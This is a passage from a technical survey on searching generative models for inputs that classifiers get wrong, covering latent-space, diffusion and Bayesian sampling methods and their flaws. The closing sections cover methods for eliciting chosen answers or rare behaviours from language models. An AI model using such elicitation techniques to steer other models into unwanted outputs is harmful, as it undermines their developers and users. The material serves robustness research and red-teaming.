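The methods so far estimate how likely a given input is. Researchers can also search a generative model for inputs that a classifier gets wrong, as Stutz and colleagues did with the latent codes of VAE-GANs. Others have applied the idea to sentences and to images generated from scratch. In all of these searches, when the classifier's answer disagrees with the label that the generator was meant to produce, either one could be wrong.

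### Searching near a chosen input

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, wanted errors that would help a person understand a classifier's decisions, which noise-like perturbations rarely do. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator G learns alongside a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. They also trained an inverter I, which estimates the code of a given image. Their adversarial example for an input x is G(z*), where z* is the code that solves

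minimise ‖z − I(x)‖, subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x).

The search draws 5,000 codes from a narrow range around I(x), the code for the input x, and widens the range in steps of 0.01 until the classifier labels at least one of the resulting images differently from x. It then keeps the image whose code is nearest to I(x). The method needs no gradients, so it also works on random forests, which combine many decision trees, and on commercial systems that only return an answer.

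On handwritten digits, the search changed the strokes instead of adding noise. Dimming the vertical stroke of a "5", for example, made one network classify it as a "3". For text, Zhao and colleagues searched the codes of a model that generates sentences. They tested a classifier that labels whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When the first sentence described a man grilling and the second said he was walking his dog, it correctly labeled the pair a contradiction, but the label changed when the second sentence became "The man is walking by the dog." They also found that Google Translate, as of October 2017, dropped the verb "eating" when translating "People sitting in a living room eating" into German.

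The condition f(G(z)) ≠ f(x) only requires the classifier's output to change, which can happen because the true label has changed. When Zhao and colleagues tried to make a classifier mistake churches for towers, the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and turned a tree into a tower. In such cases "tower" may be the right answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small changes to the latent code z preserve the class, and that some of the larger changes they saw did not preserve it.

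More accurate classifiers required larger changes to the code. The average distance was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.5% accuracy on digits and 1.61 for a network with 98.7%. The same pattern held across 80 other networks, which agrees with Stutz and colleagues' finding that on-manifold attacks succeed less often as test error falls.

However, the larger changes made the images less convincing. In a pilot study with 20 digits, participants thought 88% of the images that fooled the random forest looked handwritten, compared with 71% of those that fooled the network. Participants were not asked which digit each image showed, so some of the network's changed predictions may have been correct.

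### Generating images from scratch

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, do not start from a real image. Their generator g(z, y) takes a code z and a class y, so they can ask for a "3" and search for a code whose "3" the classifier calls an "8". The GAN also includes an auxiliary classifier c, which learns to recognise the class of real and generated images. The search starts from a random code z⁰ and uses gradient descent to minimise

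L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂.

- L₀ = −log f(y_target | g(z, y_source)) is small when the classifier under attack confidently gives the wrong answer y_target.
- L₁ = (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) penalises each of the m entries of the code for moving more than ε from its starting value. Without this term, the search might return the same image every time.
- L₂ = −log c(y_source | g(z, y_source)) is small when the auxiliary classifier still recognises the intended class.

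The weights λ₁ and λ₂ were both 100 for SVHN (house numbers) and CelebA (celebrity faces). On MNIST, λ₂ was 0, so no term in the objective penalized images that stopped showing the intended digit. The objective also has no term for how realistic the image looks, although the GAN's discriminator could have supplied a score.

A failed search restarts from a new random code, so every image in the final set fools the classifier. An image may not show the intended class, however, so Song and colleagues had five crowd workers label each one. The workers could choose any class, or "N/A" if the image was not legitimate or belonged to no class, and the majority vote set the label. On real MNIST digits, the majority matched the true label 99.6% of the time.

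The "success rate" is the share of images that the workers assigned to the intended class. The table gives this rate for three adversarially trained classifiers, with 100 images for each pair of intended and wrong classes. The last column is for a version of the attack that also adds a small amount of optimised noise to the pixels.

| Data | Accuracy on real images | Success of pixel attack | Success of latent search | Latent search with added noise |
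|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The success rates of the pixel attack and the latent search measure different things. The pixel attack's rate is the share of given images that an attacker could alter to fool the classifier. The latent search can restart as often as needed, so its rate does not show how common errors are. It could succeed 85% of the time even against a classifier that gets only one generated image in a million wrong.

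### Why certificates do not cover these images

Song and colleagues also attacked two classifiers with certified defences. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size can change the classifier's answer for a particular image. For the stronger classifier, by Kolter and Wong, certificates covered 94.2% of MNIST images against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, so such perturbations can succeed on at most 5.8%. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images per digit that fooled this classifier, and the workers accepted 88.8% of them as the intended digit. For the other classifier, by Raghunathan and colleagues, the workers accepted 86.6%.

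These results are consistent with the proofs, because a certificate for a digit x covers only images x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 0.1 for every pixel i. Two people's "7"s usually differ by far more than this, since some pixels are black in one and white in the other. In the earlier example in the plane, the rule with threshold 1.05 is correct everywhere within 0.4 of the point (1.5, 0) but misclassifies (1.02, 0). A certificate for a misclassified image would prove only that small changes cannot correct the wrong answer.

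### Whether the images are in-distribution

The latent codes that Song and colleagues find are usually close to random draws, so the images are plausible outputs of the generator. These images are in-distribution adversarial examples only if the generator matches the real data at those codes.

A generator can produce images that have visible artefacts or show the wrong class. Even if such faults are rare, they can account for most of the classifier's apparent errors. Suppose that 1% of a generator's images are faulty, and that the classifier disagrees with the intended label on half of the faulty images and on 0.1% of the sound ones. About 83% of the disagreements then come from faulty images. If the classifier were wrong on 1% of the sound images, only 34% would, so faulty images account for a larger share of the disagreements as the classifier improves. *When and Why Test Generators for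 Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites evidence of this from an earlier study by Riccio and Tonella, in which artificial inputs that caused errors were more often invalid when the system under test was of high quality.

These percentages assume random sampling. An optimiser makes the problem worse because it moves towards whatever increases the loss, whether that is a weakness of the classifier or a fault in the generator.

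Song and colleagues argue that the classifier is more likely than the generator to be at fault. A generator has few inputs and many outputs, and a classifier has the reverse. They prove an upper limit on the average change per output for linear functions with independent, bounded random weights. This limit rises with the number of inputs and falls with the number of outputs. A small step in the code should therefore change each pixel only slightly, while small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the classifier's score.

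The argument has two weak points. The weights of a trained network are not independent, and a small average change per pixel can still turn one digit into another, for example by closing the lower curve of a "5". The workers' labels suggest that the classifier was usually wrong, but not for every digit. The workers rejected 52% of the images meant to be a "1" for one certified classifier and 43% for the other.

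Other searches have produced far more faulty images. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared a variational autoencoder (VAE), a GAN and a diffusion model using the same search algorithm. The search starts from a code whose image the classifier gets right, then adds random changes and combines the most promising codes until the classifier's answer changes. Two people from a pool of 364 then judged each misclassified image. The table gives the share of misclassified images judged valid and still in the intended class, for the larger of two step sizes.

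| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 36% of 99 | 44% of 96 | 14% of 87 |
| SVHN house numbers | 12% of 66 | 18% of 83 | 4% of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% of 39 | 7% of 69 | 43% of 87 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 64% of 14 | 27% of 85 | 53% of 87 |
| ImageNet pizzas | 60% of 25 | 44% of 99 | 86% of 73 |

Only a third of the 1,104 apparent errors passed both checks. The true share may be somewhat higher, because an image counts as a failure if the two people disagreed about its validity. Both kinds of fault were common. Of the GAN's 96 digits, 29 were invalid or disputed, and another 25 were valid but had changed class.

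The GAN's 44% on MNIST is about half of what Song and colleagues achieved with their GAN, possibly because their search penalises codes that are far from the starting point, while Maryam and colleagues' search doubles its step size whenever it stops making progress. Maryam and colleagues do keep each entry of the code within the range seen in training, but this is a weak restriction. A code of 100 standard normal numbers typically has length 10, but a code with every entry equal to 3 can satisfy the restriction and has length 30.

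*ATLAS-AL* (2026), a search method that maps regions of error, also limits each entry to a fixed number of standard deviations. Even a point chosen uniformly at random from such a box would usually be atypical. With 100 entries and a limit of three standard deviations, its length would be about 17. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) instead studies truncation, which keeps codes closer to the centre of the latent space. Truncation can prevent strange images but also exclude rare ones that a classifier should be able to handle.

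A generator can also miss parts of the real data, and a search of its outputs cannot find errors there. In mode collapse, for instance, a GAN learns to produce only some of the kinds of image in its training set. Even without mode collapse, a generator with k numbers in its code can only produce images on a surface of at most k dimensions. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) raises this limit to 2k dimensions by adding the difference between two generated images to the original photograph. The resulting image need not lie on the generator's surface, so there is less assurance that it is realistic.

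### What human labelling can and cannot rule out

Having several people label each image largely rules out a change in its true class, and an "N/A" option lets them flag images that are obviously invalid. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation of such attacks, reviewed the literature and found that many papers had not evaluated image quality at all, while others had instead used automated measures that predict human perception poorly.

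But people can recognise a digit in an image that no camera or scanner would produce. In Song and colleagues' MNIST results, the workers accepted 85.2% of the images from the basic search and 85.0% of those with added noise of up to 0.3 per pixel. The noise can move an image off the manifold, but it barely changed how often the workers accepted the images. A generator could also add faint patterns that fool the classifier, and the workers would have no reason to reject the image.

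Song and colleagues also tested realism by showing people a generated image next to a real one. People picked out the generated image 76.8% of the time for one certified classifier and 78.2% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. If they recognised some images with certainty and guessed on the rest, that means they recognised 54% and 56%. People spotted pixel attacks more often, 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, when those attacks were strong enough to fool the classifiers at similar rates. Song and colleagues did not run this test on ordinary GAN images that the classifier got right, so it is unclear how many of the visible faults came from the search.

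An image that people can't tell from a real one might still be extremely rare, since people judge whether it looks possible, not how often it occurs. Song and colleagues attribute their attack's success to covariate shift, a difference between the distributions of training and test inputs. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that the images are in-distribution.

### Searching with diffusion models

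Diffusion models produce more realistic photographs than the GANs of 2018, but searching them for misclassified images can still produce ordinary adversarial perturbations. A simple search method, classifier guidance, adds the gradient of the classifier's confidence in a wrong class at each denoising step. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) found that the guided images differed from those generated without guidance only by a small perturbation. They suggest that the diffusion model keeps the image close to natural ones, while the gradient pushes it into the nearest region of error, which is often imperceptibly close. In *ScoreAdv*, Huang and Tang (2025) also observe that earlier diffusion attacks rely on repeatedly injecting gradient perturbations.

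NatADiff tries to avoid this in two ways. First, it averages the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the image, such as crops and rotations, because small perturbations often stop working when the image is transformed. Second, it steers the image towards a mixture of the two classes. To make a burger that a classifier calls a banana, it combines two directions at each step:

(1 − μ)·ω·v_burger + μ·ρ·v_both.

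Here v_burger points towards images for the prompt "burger" and v_both towards images for "banana and burger". The numbers ω and ρ set their strengths, and μ, which was 0.2 in the main experiments, sets the balance between them. The idea comes from errors on real photographs, which often contain features that a classifier associates with another class. A network that relies on water to recognise sharks may fail on a shark lying on sand.

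In each experiment, Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public text-to-image model, at about 103 seconds per image. They measured how often the images fooled the classifier that guided the search, and the average rate at which they fooled nine ImageNet classifiers, including that one. Because errors on real photographs tend to affect several classifiers at once, Collins and colleagues treat success on other classifiers as a sign that an error is natural. To check realism, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more similar. They compared the generated images with ordinary ImageNet photographs and with ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers often get wrong.

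| Search | Guiding classifier | Success on it | Average of nine | FID, ordinary photographs | FID, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack (PGD) | ResNet-50 | 99.4% | 17.6% | – | – |
| Classifier guidance, similar class | ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 45.7% | 50.2 | 92.7 |
| NatADiff, random class | ResNet-50 | 96.9% | 56.8% | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| NatADiff, similar class | ResNet-50 | 99.3% | 68.2% | 51.4 | 95.9 |
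| NatADiff, random class | ViT-H | 98.5% | 73.2% | 88.0 | 93.5 |
| NatADiff, similar class | ViT-H | 99.6% | 69.7% | 53.9 | 96.2 |

Other classifiers misclassified NatADiff's images much more often than images from simple guidance. By comparison, five other digit classifiers misclassified only 5 to 23% of the images that Song and colleagues accepted from the basic search.

The search with the highest average success, 73.2%, also had the worst FID relative to ordinary photographs. Collins and colleagues say that it was hard to make the diffusion model fool ViT-H, a large transformer, with a random target class, and that the resulting artefacts "artificially inflate" the success rate. Choosing a target class similar to the true one avoided most of these artefacts. But with ResNet-50 as the guide, the images then resembled the natural errors in ImageNet-A less closely than images from simple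 guidance did. The claim that NatADiff's images resemble natural errors more closely therefore holds for random target classes, but not consistently for similar ones, which gave better pictures.

FID is also a crude check. A set of real photographs scored 58.0 against the ordinary ImageNet photographs, worse than several sets of generated images. FID also cannot detect wrong labels, which matters because the success rates treat the class in the prompt as the true one, and an image of a burger and a banana may have two correct answers. Simple guidance from ResNet-50 towards a random class fooled the other classifiers on 26 to 35% of images, although its perturbations are small and pixel attacks transferred poorly. The classifiers might have misclassified many of those images even without guidance.

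Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, had people check both the labels and the realism of the generated images. Their method, HyNeA, first generates an image from random noise. It then trains a small network attached to the diffusion model, for up to 2,500 steps per image, until the system under test makes the desired error. The training loss is the sum of the pixel-space distance from the first image and the system's loss for the desired wrong answer. They tested HyNeA on ten ImageNet classes, facial attributes and object detection in street scenes.

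Human evaluators judged whether each image kept its original label, with "unsure" as an option, and rated its realism from 0 to 1. Weissl and colleagues report that HyNeA found 20 to 100% more relevant failures than two earlier generators in about the same time, and that people rated its images up to 90% more realistic. These are relative gains, so a rise from 0.4 to 0.76 would count as 90% more realistic even though the images would still have visible faults.

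The loss may also favour the kind of image that Collins and colleagues were trying to avoid. It rewards the smallest pixel change that causes an error, which could be a faint perturbation that the diffusion model can produce. People would rate such an image as realistic and correctly labelled. Researchers could test for this by blurring, cropping or slightly rotating HyNeA's images and running the classifier again. If an error disappeared, that would suggest a fragile perturbation, while an error that persisted would more likely come from the image's visible content.

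## Sampling likely inputs that receive a chosen confidence

The searches described so far look for a misclassified image close to a starting point, or for one that raises the classifier's loss. BAYES-TREX, by Booth and colleagues, instead samples images that receive roughly the confidence a user chooses, such as 100% for "cube" or an even split between "1" and "7". It favors images that are probable under a generative model. If the generative model leaves out a class, confident predictions of that class should be errors. The samples can show what a classifier's confident errors look like, but not how often they occur.

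### The posterior over a prediction level set

A prediction level set contains all inputs to which a classifier f gives the same specified confidence t. An inspector wants the inputs in this set that are likely under the data distribution p(x). Bayes' rule gives their distribution, which is called the posterior:

p(x | f(x) = t) = p(x) · P(f(x) = t | x) / P(f(x) = t).

The classifier is deterministic, so P(f(x) = t | x) is 1 for inputs in the level set and 0 for all others. The posterior is therefore the data distribution restricted to the level set.

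Sampling directly from the inputs that receive an exact confidence is infeasible. Confidence usually changes smoothly from one image to the next, so the images with exactly 50% confidence form a thin surface with no volume, much as the points exactly 100 metres above sea level form a line on a map. A random draw has zero probability of landing on that surface. If the target is exactly 100%, there are no such images to sample, because standard networks give every class a probability above zero.

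Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the usual way to sample from a distribution that is hard to draw from directly. It proposes many steps through the space and accepts or rejects each one so that, in the long run, it visits every region in proportion to that region's probability. But this posterior is zero everywhere off the surface, so its values there don't show which steps lead closer to the surface.

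Booth and colleagues therefore widen the level set. In effect, they read the classifier's confidence with an instrument that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and ask which images could have produced the reading t. For a target of 100% in class i, the posterior becomes

p(x | u = 1) ∝ p(x) · exp(−(1 − fᵢ(x))² / (2σ²)),

where u is the noisy reading and fᵢ(x) is the confidence in class i. The second factor is a weight that falls as the confidence moves away from the target. A smaller σ brings the samples closer to the exact level set but makes sampling harder, and a larger σ brings them closer to ordinary draws from the data distribution. Booth and colleagues use σ = 0.05 throughout.

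The method uses two targets to sample images that are ambiguous between two classes. The gap between the two classes' confidences should be 0, and the lower of the two should exceed the highest confidence among the other classes by 0.5.

*Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, introduced level-set sampling. It widened the level set with a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1) and controlled the width with a number α. An experiment with two classes used a loose setting, α = 10. When the target was an even split, an image with 90% confidence in one class still received 1.4% of the weight of an evenly split image. By comparison, the Gaussian version with σ = 0.05 gives a weight of about 10⁻¹⁴ when a single confidence is off by 0.4.

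### Trading confidence against likelihood

For handwritten digits and clothing, the method samples the latent code z of a generative model g instead of the pixels. The codes follow a standard Gaussian distribution, so apart from a constant, the logarithm of the widened posterior is

−½ · ‖z‖² − ½ · ((1 − fᵢ(g(z))) / σ)².

The two terms have the same form, so it is easy to compare a loss of likelihood with a loss of confidence. The table shows the weight of several confidences when the target is 100%, and the distance from the centre at which a code's density has fallen by the same factor.

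| Confidence | Weight | Distance with the same penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 97% | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 2 |
| 85% | 0.011 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 × 10⁻²² | 10 |

The method allows small departures from the target confidence but penalises large ones heavily. A fall in confidence from 100% to 85% multiplies the density by 0.011, the same factor as moving one entry of the code from 0 to 3. A fall to 50% reduces the density as much as moving the code 10 units from the centre. The codes have five entries, so their typical length is about 2.2, and only about one random code in 2 × 10¹⁹ lies 10 or more units out.

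The sampler therefore accepts rare inputs when no common one meets the target. Suppose one generated image in a billion receives 100% confidence and all the others receive 50%. The rare images have a total weight of 10⁻⁹ and the others total 2 × 10⁻²², so almost every sample will be a rare image. The preference for likely images matters mainly when several kinds of image meet the target about equally well.

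Reports of a sample's confidence should therefore include its density. For Gaussian codes, the code's squared length is enough. In five dimensions it averages 5 and exceeds 11.1 in only 5% of draws, so a squared length of 13 would be uncommon and 100 would be practically impossible. The squared length measures how typical the code is, and it is informative about real images only if the generator matches them.

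Booth and colleagues check only the samples' confidence numerically. To show that the samples are also likely, they use t-SNE, a method for drawing many-dimensional points in two dimensions, to plot the codes of two sets of ambiguous images among randomly drawn codes. The samples lie among the random codes, near the boundaries between classes. However, t-SNE preserves which points are neighbours much better than it preserves density, so the plot cannot show how rare the samples are.

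### The two samplers

CLEVR is a collection of computer-rendered scenes containing spheres, cubes and cylinders. The latent code of a scene is a list of its objects with their positions, colours and other properties, and Booth and colleagues set the distribution of these properties themselves. The rendering program provides no gradients, so they use random-walk Metropolis sampling:

1. Start with a scene.
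2. Propose a slightly different one, with small Gaussian changes to the positions and occasional changes to properties such as colour.
3. Render the new scene, run the classifier on it, and multiply the scene's prior probability by the weight for its confidence.
4. Move to the new scene if this product is higher than before. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old one.
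5. Repeat until there are 500 samples.

For two equally likely scenes, the sampler always accepts a move from 90% confidence to 97% and accepts the reverse move about one time in six.

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, both the generator and the classifier have gradients, so Booth and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method moves the code like a ball rolling over a landscape whose valleys are regions of high posterior density. Because the slope guides the ball, it can travel further in one step than a random walk could. They collect 2,000 samples for each target. At the speeds they report, a run takes about 30 minutes for CLEVR, 40 for MNIST and 65 for Fashion-MNIST.

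Booth and colleagues have no reliable test of whether a run has been long enough, and they chose these numbers based on the quality of the results and the computation required. If two kinds of error lie far apart, with correctly classified images in between, a run may find only one of them or sample them in the wrong proportions. They also limit the method to short latent codes, because MCMC in long ones remains an open problem.

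### When the sampler finds nothing

An inspector may also want to see inputs that a classifier splits evenly between two classes. Booth and colleagues used a VAE to find such images for 38 of the 45 pairs of digits and 28 of the 45 pairs of clothing classes. They found none for "0" and "7", which look very different.

Samples with other splits of confidence between two classes can show which features matter. As the target confidence shifted from "8" to "9", the digit's lower circle shrank towards a single stroke. When the confidence was split between T-shirts and trousers, most images had short sleeves at the top and two separate legs at the bottom. The legs appeared even when the classifier gave trousers only 10% confidence.

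The sampler rarely found ambiguous images with a GAN, which produces sharper digits than the VAE. Either the sampler could not explore the GAN's codes efficiently, or the classifier rarely splits its confidence on sharp images. To find out which, Booth and colleagues trained another classifier to divide its confidence equally between the digit in the image and the next digit up. With this classifier and the same GAN, the sampler succeeded for all ten pairs of neighbouring digits, so they concluded that the original classifier rarely splits its confidence on sharp images.

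This rules out a general failure to sample from the GAN, but it is an easy test. The modified classifier is meant to be undecided between "0" and "1" on every "0", which is about a tenth of all images. If the original classifier were undecided on only one image in a million, the sampler might still miss such images. A failure to find examples is therefore weak evidence that none exist. Booth and colleagues similarly warn that people may trust a classifier too much because the method found no errors in it.

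### Leaving a class out of the generator

When the generator is trained on every class, the classifier correctly labels most images to which it assigns high confidence. In Booth and colleagues' first test with the ordinary digit and clothing generators, the confident samples included no errors. To find errors, *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks* proposes leaving one class out of the generator's training data. Booth and colleagues train a GAN without the "1"s, for example, and then sample images that the classifier confidently labels "1".

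In the earlier example in the plane, the corresponding step is to generate only "plus" inputs, which are spread evenly from x₁ = 1 to 2. Suppose the rule with its threshold at 1.05 has a confidence in "minus" of

1 / (1 + exp(100 · (x₁ − 1.05))).

This is 99% at x₁ = 1 and 88% at 1.03. With a target of 100% for "minus" and σ = 0.05, nearly all samples fall between 1 and 1.03, where the rule gives the wrong answer with high confidence.

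Removing a class barely changes the density of the remaining images, so those that were likely before are still likely. If the class makes up a tenth of the data and does not overlap with the others, the density of every other image rises by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

Leaving a class out of the GAN's training data does not guarantee that the sampled images are errors, because classes can overlap. Suppose that a few "8"s are so thin that they look like "1"s, and that 99% of all real images with this shape are "1"s. A perfect classifier would give the shape 99% confidence in "1". A GAN trained without "1"s would still produce the shape occasionally, because of the thin "8"s, and the sampler would select it. But "1" is the right answer for it under the definition of Stutz and colleagues. With a perfect classifier, the sampler would return only correctly classified images like this.

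Wrong labels in the training data may also let through some examples of the missing class, and any GAN can generate images of the wrong class, so someone has to check what the sampled images show. CLEVR doesn't require this check, because a scene built only from cylinders and cubes cannot contain a sphere.

The method also fails when the sampler cannot reach the target. For digits, the samples' average confidence in the missing class was between 95 and 99%, but some other targets were harder to reach.

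| Missing class | Average confidence | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaker | 97% | 3 points |
| Pullover | 89% | 3 points |
| Trousers | sampling failed | – |
| One cylinder (CLEVR) | 97% | 2 points |
| One sphere (CLEVR) | 84% | 27 points |
| Two cylinders (CLEVR) | 55% | 23 points |

Other clothes may never resemble trousers enough for the classifier to confuse them, or the sampler may have missed the ones that do. For two cylinders, the average confidence is far from the target, but Booth and colleagues show individual scenes that the classifier confidently got wrong. An inspector should therefore check each sample's confidence as well as the average.

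### Tracing a confident error to part of the image

One CLEVR scene that the sampler found contains only cylinders and cubes, but the classifier is 97.1% confident that it contains one sphere. Booth and colleagues computed a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each pixel affects the output. It highlighted a small red cylinder. When they rendered the scene again without this cylinder, the confidence in one sphere fell to 0.1%.

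In another scene, with three cylinders and two spheres, the classifier was 93.5% confident that there was one cube. They removed each object in turn. Removing a shiny red cylinder at the front reduced the confidence the most, to 29.0%.

Removing objects gives better evidence than the saliency maps. In a third scene, the map mainly highlighted a red cone and a blue cylinder, but removing either did not change the prediction. The error came from a grey cone that the map had barely marked.

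Removing an object shows that the classifier's error depends on it, but not which of its properties is responsible. The red cylinder could resemble a sphere because of its colour, its size or the way it reflects light. The scene is a list of known properties, so an inspector could change one at a time and render the scene again, which would be harder with a photograph.

The samples of digits and clothing show which classes the classifier confuses. It labelled some thin "8"s as "1" and some "6"s and "9"s as "4". Booth and colleagues note that a person might make the same mistakes, so some of these labels may not be errors. Most confusions between clothes were also between similar classes, such as sneakers and ankle boots. The classifier also labelled chunky shoes as bags, which was less expected. This suggests that it relies on a bulky outline to recognise bags, but that hypothesis still needs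 to be tested by changing only the shoe's outline.

### Classes and images the classifier never saw

BAYES-TREX can also use a data distribution that differs from the classifier's training data. To test the CLEVR classifier on an unfamiliar shape, Booth and colleagues added cones to the scenes and removed the cubes. The sampler found scenes in which the classifier reported cubes with high confidence, and a saliency map suggested that the classifier had mistaken cones for cubes. The classifier also mistook cones for cylinders and spheres.

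They did the same with clothing by training a classifier on five classes, including sandals, shirts and ankle boots, and a GAN on the other five. The classifier was about 99% confident that some sneakers were sandals or ankle boots, which is understandable because it had no class for sneakers. It was equally confident that some bags were sandals, shirts or ankle boots.

These images are likely under the sampler's distribution, but not under the one that produced the classifier's training data. They are in-distribution errors only if the classifier will be used on such objects. None of the labels available to the classifier is correct for these images, so the error is in its confidence rather than its choice of label.

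The last experiment is about domain adaptation, or adjusting a classifier to a new kind of data. Booth and colleagues trained one classifier only on labelled house numbers from SVHN, and another with a method called ADDA, which also uses unlabelled MNIST digits. ADDA raised accuracy on MNIST from 61% to 71%. They then sampled digits that each classifier labelled with high confidence and checked ten images per class by hand. The ADDA classifier was right on 72% of these images, and the classifier trained only on SVHN was right on 80%.

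| Classifier | All MNIST digits | Confident samples |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on house numbers only | 61% | 80% |
| Trained with ADDA | 71% | 72% |

Booth and colleagues conclude that ADDA makes the classifier more overconfident. But with 100 images per classifier, the difference of 8 percentage points has a margin of error of about 12, so it could easily have arisen by chance. The images from one run may also resemble each other, which would make the true margin larger. For instance, all the images shown for "1" with the ADDA-trained classifier were really "0"s.

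The evidence that both classifiers are overconfident on these samples is much stronger. The average confidence was over 99% for every digit, so a classifier whose confidence matched its accuracy would have been right on nearly all the samples. But the samples include the same number of images for each predicted digit, however often the classifier predicts it, so the 72% and 80% don't measure accuracy across all confident predictions on ordinary digits.

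### Why the samples do not give a failure rate

The denominator in Bayes' rule, P(f(x) = t), is the probability that an input drawn from the data distribution receives the target confidence. In the widened version, it measures how often inputs receive a confidence near the target. An MCMC sampler never calculates the denominator because it uses only ratios of posterior densities, where the denominator cancels out.

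The samples could therefore look the same whether the confident errors made up one input in twenty or one in a million.

Random sampling can estimate a failure rate, but it requires many inputs when errors are rare. If the rate is one in a million, estimating it to within about 10% takes roughly 100 errors, and so about 100 million inputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) treats predicting rare failures as a separate problem and traces it to earlier work on image classifiers and self-driving cars.

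### Confident predictions on images unlike the data

Without p(x), the formula for the widened posterior would contain only the weight for the classifier's confidence. Suhail and Sethi (2025) take this kind of approach in *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, training a generator to produce images that a fixed classifier assigns to a chosen class with near certainty.

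Two of the four parts of the generator's loss measure how far the classifier's output is from full confidence in the chosen class, and the other two encourage the images to differ from one another. None rewards an image for being likely under the training data. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the classifiers were almost completely confident about images that looked nothing like their training data. Suhail and Sethi judge this difference by eye and do not measure how far the images are from the data.

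Their result fits the measurements by Salvatore and colleagues, who found that ordinary networks have a region of confidently classified images that extends in nearly every direction of pixel space. Most of that region contains no real images, so a search that ignores likelihood will usually end up in a part without them.

Suhail and Sethi's images show that high confidence does not mean an input resembles the training data, so a system cannot use confidence alone to reject unusual inputs. A separate test for unusual inputs could fix that problem, but it would not help with the scene that contains no sphere, because nothing about that scene is unusual.

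### Likely prompts that elicit a chosen answer

The same idea applies to language models, with prompts in place of images. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, look for questions q that lead a model to give a particular answer a. Searches that only maximise the probability of the answer, P(a | q), tend to return unreadable strings of word fragments and symbols. They correspond to images that a classifier labels confidently although no camera would produce them. Nando Tezoh and colleagues instead sample from

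P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) · P(q),

where P(q) is the probability that the language model itself assigns to the question.

They use a form of Metropolis sampling that replaces, inserts or deletes words or parts of words. Each run starts from a question written by a reverse model, which they trained to take an answer and produce a question from its last word to its first. They tested the method on 371 question–answer pairs with a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. In 329 cases, a language model acting as judge chose the sampled question over those from three optimisation methods.

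The prior P(q) explains only part of this success. One of the three competing methods also maximised P(a | q) · P(q), yet it returned gibberish when it started from random text. When it started from the reverse model's question, its results were much closer to the sampler's. A search that starts too far from readable prompts may never reach them, even if its objective favours them. The judge compared the sampler only with the versions that started from random text, so the 329 wins exaggerate the advantage of sampling.

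BAYESPROMPT also gives the target less weight relative to likelihood than BAYES-TREX does. In BAYESPROMPT, the log posterior drops by 2.1 if the probability of the target answer falls from 80% to 10%, but by 6.9 if the question includes a single word that the model considers a one-in-a-thousand choice. The sampler can therefore miss the target answer to keep the question fluent. In BAYES-TREX, a fall in confidence from 100% to 50% lowers the log posterior by 50, so the sampler accepts less likely inputs to reach the target. In one BAYESPROMPT example, the target answer was Sebastian Vettel, the youngest Formula 1 world champion, but the sampled question was "what is the most racing drivers worldwide today", and the model answered Lewis Hamilton.

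This balance is adjustable. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train a language model to write prompts x that make another model produce a text y. Their objective rewards a high P(y | x), variety among the prompts, and fluency. If variety and fluency both have weight β, the best possible prompt writer produces prompts in proportion to

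P(x) · P(y | x)^(1/β).

Li and colleagues point out that this is the ordinary posterior when β = 1. With β = 0.1, the penalty for a fall in the probability of y from 80% to 10% is 21 instead of 2.1, so a smaller β has much the same effect as a smaller σ in BAYES-TREX. In both studies, a "likely" prompt is one to which a language model assigns high probability, which may differ from what people type.

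It is hard to tell whether samples like these follow the posterior. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested this for a simpler task, sampling a model's responses to a fixed prompt. They drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from a small model and picked out those with a particular feature, such as a swear word or a Chinese character. This gave them true posterior samples to compare with those from other samplers, even for features that appear in only one response in 100,000.

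No sampler was accurate and also used little compute. In one task, the model explained an idiom, and the posterior covered the rare explanations that contained a swear word. Changing the model's internal activations to encourage swearing produced strings of broken words that included a swear word, which met the condition but looked nothing like the model's real responses. Training the model on true samples from the posterior worked much better, but finding enough of them took millions of model runs.

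An accurate sampler could also be used to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. If the sampler produces response y with probability q(y) and the original model produces it with probability p(y), the estimate is the average of p(y)/q(y) over the sampler's responses, counting those without the behaviour as zero. Xun and colleagues found that samplers closer to the posterior gave more accurate estimates. The same calculation would work for latent codes and misclassified images, but it requires the sampler's own probabilities, which the MCMC runs in BAYES-TREX do not provide.

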